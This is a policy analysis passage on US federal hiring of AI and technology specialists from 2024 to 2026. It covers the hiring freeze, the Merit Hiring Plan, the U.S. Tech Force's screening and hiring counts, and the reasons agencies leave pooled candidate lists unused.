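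On 14 August 2024, OPM and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued the memo *Improving the Federal Hiring Experience* (M-24-16). It gave agencies broad guidance on recruiting, hiring and keeping skilled staff. Berry and colleagues note in their toolkit that the memo encouraged agencies to use job titles applicants would recognise.

Job titles mattered in AI hiring because the official ones were often obscure. Michael Boyce, who directed the AI Corps at DHS, told a 2024 conference that many AI specialists did not know what an "IT specialist" was. His team had advertised for an "artificial intelligence technology expert" instead.

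The Department of Housing and Urban Development cut its average hiring time from 97 days to 57 after it adopted the memo's practices and made other changes, according to Federal News Network's *3 ways federal hiring changed over the last year*. Those other changes and the lack of a comparison group make the memo's own effect hard to isolate. The figure also covers the department's hiring in general, not AI jobs or pooled hiring specifically.

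OPM meanwhile aimed to lead or assist 28 pooled or shared hiring actions across all occupations by 30 September 2025, resulting in 700 hires, according to *Streamline the hiring experience through the use of pooled/shared hiring actions*. That is an average of 25 hires per action, slightly more than the average of 23.5 acceptances from the four pooled SME-QA actions. OPM's *Agency Priority Goals* reports that it launched 18 actions in the 2024 fiscal year, four more than planned.

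## Hiring freeze, Tech Force and the problem of unused lists, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order and froze most civilian hiring. He also turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for his cost-cutting programme. The 2024 list of data scientists stayed open, but agencies needed an exemption from the freeze to hire from it.

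### The freeze and the data scientist list

OPM added the freeze to its request form for the list in February 2025. The HR official making the request had to confirm personally that the vacancy met one of three conditions:

- It related directly to immigration enforcement, national security or public safety.
- It related directly to providing Social Security, Medicare or veterans' benefits.
- OPM's acting director had exempted it explicitly and in writing.

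The freeze did not exempt AI or technical work as such. A data scientist looking for fraud in Medicare claims might have met the second condition, but one forecasting electricity demand at the Department of Energy would probably have needed the acting director's approval. OPM has not published how many requests it received, so the number of hires the freeze prevented is unknown. The candidates had applied a year earlier, and many had probably found other work.

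Trump extended the freeze until October 2025, then replaced it with an order that made agencies hire according to annual staffing plans. By May 2026, the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). By comparison, all 17 SME-QA actions had produced a total of 274 accepted offers.

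### Reforms that continued

Expert assessment outlasted the order and the office that had promoted it. The Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024, favours tests of skills and competencies and gives SMEs a larger role in hiring. The Merit Hiring Plan, which the White House and OPM issued on 29 May 2025, builds on the act. It restricts self-assessments and requires agencies to use a technical or alternative assessment for their postings and to drop unnecessary degree requirements. Agencies must also cut average hiring time to under 80 days, partly by using talent pools and shared certificates. OPM still trains agency staff to teach SME-QA to their colleagues.

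The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, welcomed these parts of the plan, and its *Breaking Down the New Memos on Federal Hiring* credits OPM with going further than its predecessors on skills assessment. A former personnel chief at the Interior Department questioned how new the measures were, writing in Government Executive (2025) that agencies had already worked on shared certificates and that Interior had used SMEs with USDS's help in 2019.

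The plan introduced free-response questions. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reports that some ask applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders, and that federal workers have challenged them in court as a "loyalty test". If the questions deter good applicants, as the challengers argue, better assessments later cannot make up for the loss.

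### How Tech Force screens applicants

OPM announced the U.S. Tech Force on 15 December 2025. It first aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year jobs across the government. OPM recruits and assesses the applicants, while agencies select, employ and pay them. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, help train the recruits and can let managers take leave to work for the government.

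The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), a bulletin for the department's HR staff, sets out the rules. Most of the jobs are GS-14 posts in the 2210 series. Agencies fill them under Schedule A(r), an authority for fellowships outside the competitive service, and can extend an appointment to four years in total. Applicants must pass three stages:

1. They take a standard technical test, such as one from the company CodeSignal.
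2. Reviewers check their résumés for minimum qualifications and specialised experience.
3. Interviewers question them about their experience and technical skills, and pass or fail them.

OPM then applies veterans' preference and puts the successful applicants on shared certificates. It released the first two in March 2026, with 353 candidates for software engineering jobs and 201 for data jobs. OPM, Commerce and the press have variously called the data candidates data analysts, data engineers and data scientists. Those are different jobs, and a manager would need to know which one the candidates trained for.

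Tech Force differs from SME-QA mainly in its first step, a purchased test that can remove weak applicants before anyone reads a résumé. The SME-QA pilots began with experts reading résumés, which limited how many people could apply. Just under 10,000 people had applied to Tech Force by March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates for agencies to consider*, nearly 20 times as many as in the 2021 data scientist action.

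However, a standard test may fit a particular job less closely than questions written by people who do that job. Commerce's bulletin does not specify whether practitioners review the résumés and conduct the interviews, as they did in SME-QA. Even so, Tech Force tests applicants more thoroughly than the 2024 data scientist pool did, since that pool had neither a technical test nor an interview.

Early opinions of the candidates are mixed. Eric Sidle, chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), told FedScoop that they were "impressive" and praised the screening. A person familiar with the programme said that the candidates lacked the experience and skills usual at GS-14, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Both views could be right, because a recent graduate can write excellent code without having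 led a large project.

### Veterans' preference after the tests

Tech Force, like SME-QA, applies veterans' preference only to people who have passed. Even so, Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the programme that sets security standards for cloud services used by the government, objected. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026), he complains that Tech Force would not let his team consider other candidates "until we made offers to all the veterans first". The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, put him on leave and said that his remarks denigrated veterans' preference.

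Waterman wanted people who had worked on commercial cloud services. Candidates can pass a general software engineering assessment without that experience, and if his account is accurate, he could not look past the veterans on the list to find someone who had it. Another round of tests could identify such specialists, but it would take up some of the time that pooling should save.

### Kupor's case for centralized hiring

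OPM Director Scott Kupor wants to move 60 per cent of federal hiring opportunities to shared certificates over the next few years. "We're nowhere near that today," he told a Federal News Network event in March 2026. He argues that shared certificates let people apply only once and save agencies from repeating the same recruitment and screening. Agencies can still interview candidates again to check that they suit the job.

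By 2 June 2026, OPM had 3,529 qualified candidates available in its cross-government pools, according to Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, a memo to agency heads. Of these, 1,829 were in technology:

| Pool | Grade | Assessment | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force software engineers | GS-14 | Technical test, résumé review, interviews | 431 |
| Tech Force project managers | GS-14 | Technical test, résumé review, interview | 271 |
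| Tech Force data analysts | GS-14 | Technical test, résumé review, interviews | 209 |
| IT specialists | GS-9 and GS-11 | OPM's USA Hire tests, résumé review | 369 |
| CyberCorps scholarship holders | Entry level | Separate vetting | 549 |

So only half of the technology candidates had come through Tech Force's three stages. The non-technology candidates among the 3,529 were for project management, HR, contracting and finance jobs.

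In the memo, Kupor told agencies to check the pools before advertising similar jobs, name a senior official responsible for each priority occupation, and set internal targets for interviews, selections and offers. Personnel chiefs were to track selections and refusals, but he asked them to share only recurring barriers with OPM, not the counts.

In August, OPM repeated the message in its guidance for the staffing plans due from agencies on 30 September. Agencies had to include hiring strategies for AI and other technical roles and, where applicable, use Tech Force's shared certificates (CDO Magazine). The guidance also set a government-wide goal that at least 33 per cent of external hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

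### How many Tech Force candidates have started work

Officials have released counts of candidates, hires and people at work on different dates in 2026:

| Date | What officials counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Candidates on the first three certificates | 717 |
| 27 May | Hires | About 200 |
| 27 May | People who had started work | About 10 |
| 2 June | Candidates available | 911 |
| June | People who had started work | About 60 |
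| 17 November | People who had started work | About 500 |

Kupor gave the November figure, half of the original goal, in remarks reported by FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). In December 2025 he had said all 1,000 might be in place by the end of March. OPM says it is still hiring and will reach the goal.

Officials did not say in May what they counted as "hires". Only about 10 people had started, so most of the 200 had probably accepted offers and were waiting to begin. OPM has not released separate totals for selections, accepted offers and refusals. The Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, wrote in April that he had "already recruited over 100 people", but almost none of them can have started work by then.

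Five hundred is still a large number compared with earlier efforts. The four pooled SME-QA actions led to 94 accepted offers, and OPM counted just over 250 AI practitioners hired in the first year of Biden's AI talent surge. But five hundred is about 3 per cent of the number of IT staff the government had lost by May.

### Why agencies leave lists unused

A long list of available candidates may mean that recruitment has gone well, or that agencies are not hiring from it. FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, an essay from spring 2026, explains how agencies can leave such a list unused. It draws mainly on its author's experience working on pooled hiring at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

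The paper argues that the main design error comes after screening. Agencies share a list of candidates, but each interviews and makes offers on its own timetable. A candidate may have to repeat much the same interview for three agencies, or may hear nothing until the certificate expires. The paper recommends that agencies hold interviews on the same days, let managers make offers within 48 hours, and bring in new employees in groups.

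The essay has no figures for candidates lost in this way, but there are some for the older Presidential Management Fellows programme, in which OPM chose finalists centrally and agencies decided whether to interview and hire them. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, reports that on average half of the finalists did not get federal jobs in the ten years before the programme ended in 2025. Agencies also had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, so separate interviews were not the only deterrent. LawAI suggests a matching system like the one that places medical graduates in hospitals, which would reduce competition for the same people.

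In October 2026, OPM promoted a virtual hiring fair for early-career candidates already in the federal hiring process, which may have been a step towards joint interviews. Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM touts ‘hire-palooza’ event for early-career employees* that a good-government group complained OPM had provided little information about the event.

Some agencies also screened candidates again because they did not trust an assessment they had not run. OPM required them to verify that the original criteria suited their vacancy, and in the FAS author's experience this check could grow into a second or third screening. OPM's form for the 2024 data scientist pool asked a manager or SME only to certify the criteria, not to retest candidates. But it also warned of a "significant risk" of hiring unqualified people if an agency skipped this step, and made the agency solely responsible for using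 the announcement properly. Those terms might well have led a cautious HR office to screen everyone again.

One proposed remedy is to have the hiring agencies' own experts help design the assessment, which should increase trust in it. Managers using the 2024 pool had good reason to add their own technical interview, but it is harder to justify repeating an interview that Tech Force has already held.

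Demand can also disappear while OPM or a lead agency is building the list. Agencies say they want to hire, then lose the money or change their plans, as happened in the first customer experience action. The author would admit only agencies with named, funded positions and require those that failed to hire to explain why publicly to the President's Management Council, a group of senior agency officials. This would discourage vague promises, although it could not have protected a pool from the 2025 freeze. Tech Force remains exposed to this problem because agencies pay recruits from their own budgets. LawAI recommends that Congress provide money specifically for these recruits.

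Many managers do not know that a suitable list exists. OPM announces pools to agency leaders and personnel chiefs, but the FAS paper found that the news often failed to reach managers who were already drafting an announcement for the same job. Most managers hire rarely, so they have little reason to learn a new procedure. The paper recommends telling managers and HR specialists about pools directly, early enough for them to prepare.

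A manager can start a new announcement in USA Staffing, OPM's hiring system, without seeing that a matching certificate is open. One proposal is to add a compulsory check at that point. Anyone about to advertise for a GS-12 data scientist, for example, would see the open certificate and have to decline it before continuing.

The August 2024 hiring memo had already told agencies to check shared lists first, but the author says they mostly did not. Kupor's June 2026 memo gave the same instruction but added named officials and targets, which may give it more force. The claims about managers' awareness and the software rest on the author's experience, not on a survey or a count of duplicate announcements. OPM could test them by comparing the series, grade and location of new USAJOBS announcements with those of the lists open at the time.

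The essay gives more specific evidence about missing assessments. When OPM and the Permitting Council, which coordinates federal reviews of infrastructure projects, set up a pool for environmental protection specialists, they found that some grades had no standard assessments and had to spend time developing them. The author recommends preparing assessments and position descriptions before advertising, and keeping pools for common jobs open continuously.

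### How well the FAS explanation fits

Tech Force is a partial counterexample to the author's main argument. Its agencies interview candidates and make offers separately, yet about 500 people were at work eight months after the first certificates were issued. The author anticipated some success because OPM's leaders were giving the programme close attention and helping to resolve problems behind the scenes. Kupor has described some of those problems, telling Nextgov/FCW that agencies were not used to hiring from central lists and that HR officials were confused about which rules applied.

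The May figures also indicate a delay after selection that the essay hardly discusses. Agencies had hired about 190 people from the lists who had not yet started. HUD was only then reaching background checks for its selections, and the Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in June that bringing in new employees took a long time. Joint interviews would not shorten that stage, although starting recruits in groups might.

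The successes the essay cites only partly support its argument. The Department of Agriculture hired 39 HR specialists from one certificate, which shows that a single assessment can fill many similar jobs. But all 39 went to one department, and without the length of the list or the number of vacancies, it is impossible to calculate how many qualified people were left unhired. The essay also cites roughly 5,000 hires during the Biden administration's infrastructure drive, but does not separate those made through pools from the rest.

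According to the author, these efforts worked because agencies had firm demand, a shared design and pressure from senior officials. Since all three were present, the examples do not show which mattered most. If pressure from senior officials did, Kupor's 60 per cent goal will be difficult to reach, because OPM's leaders cannot give every routine vacancy the attention they gave Tech Force.

### The AI Talent Act

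The AI Talent Act would put pooled hiring and SME assessments into law. Members of both parties introduced it on 10 December 2025, five days before OPM announced Tech Force. LawAI supports such measures because they would help federal hiring teams assess AI specialists. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.
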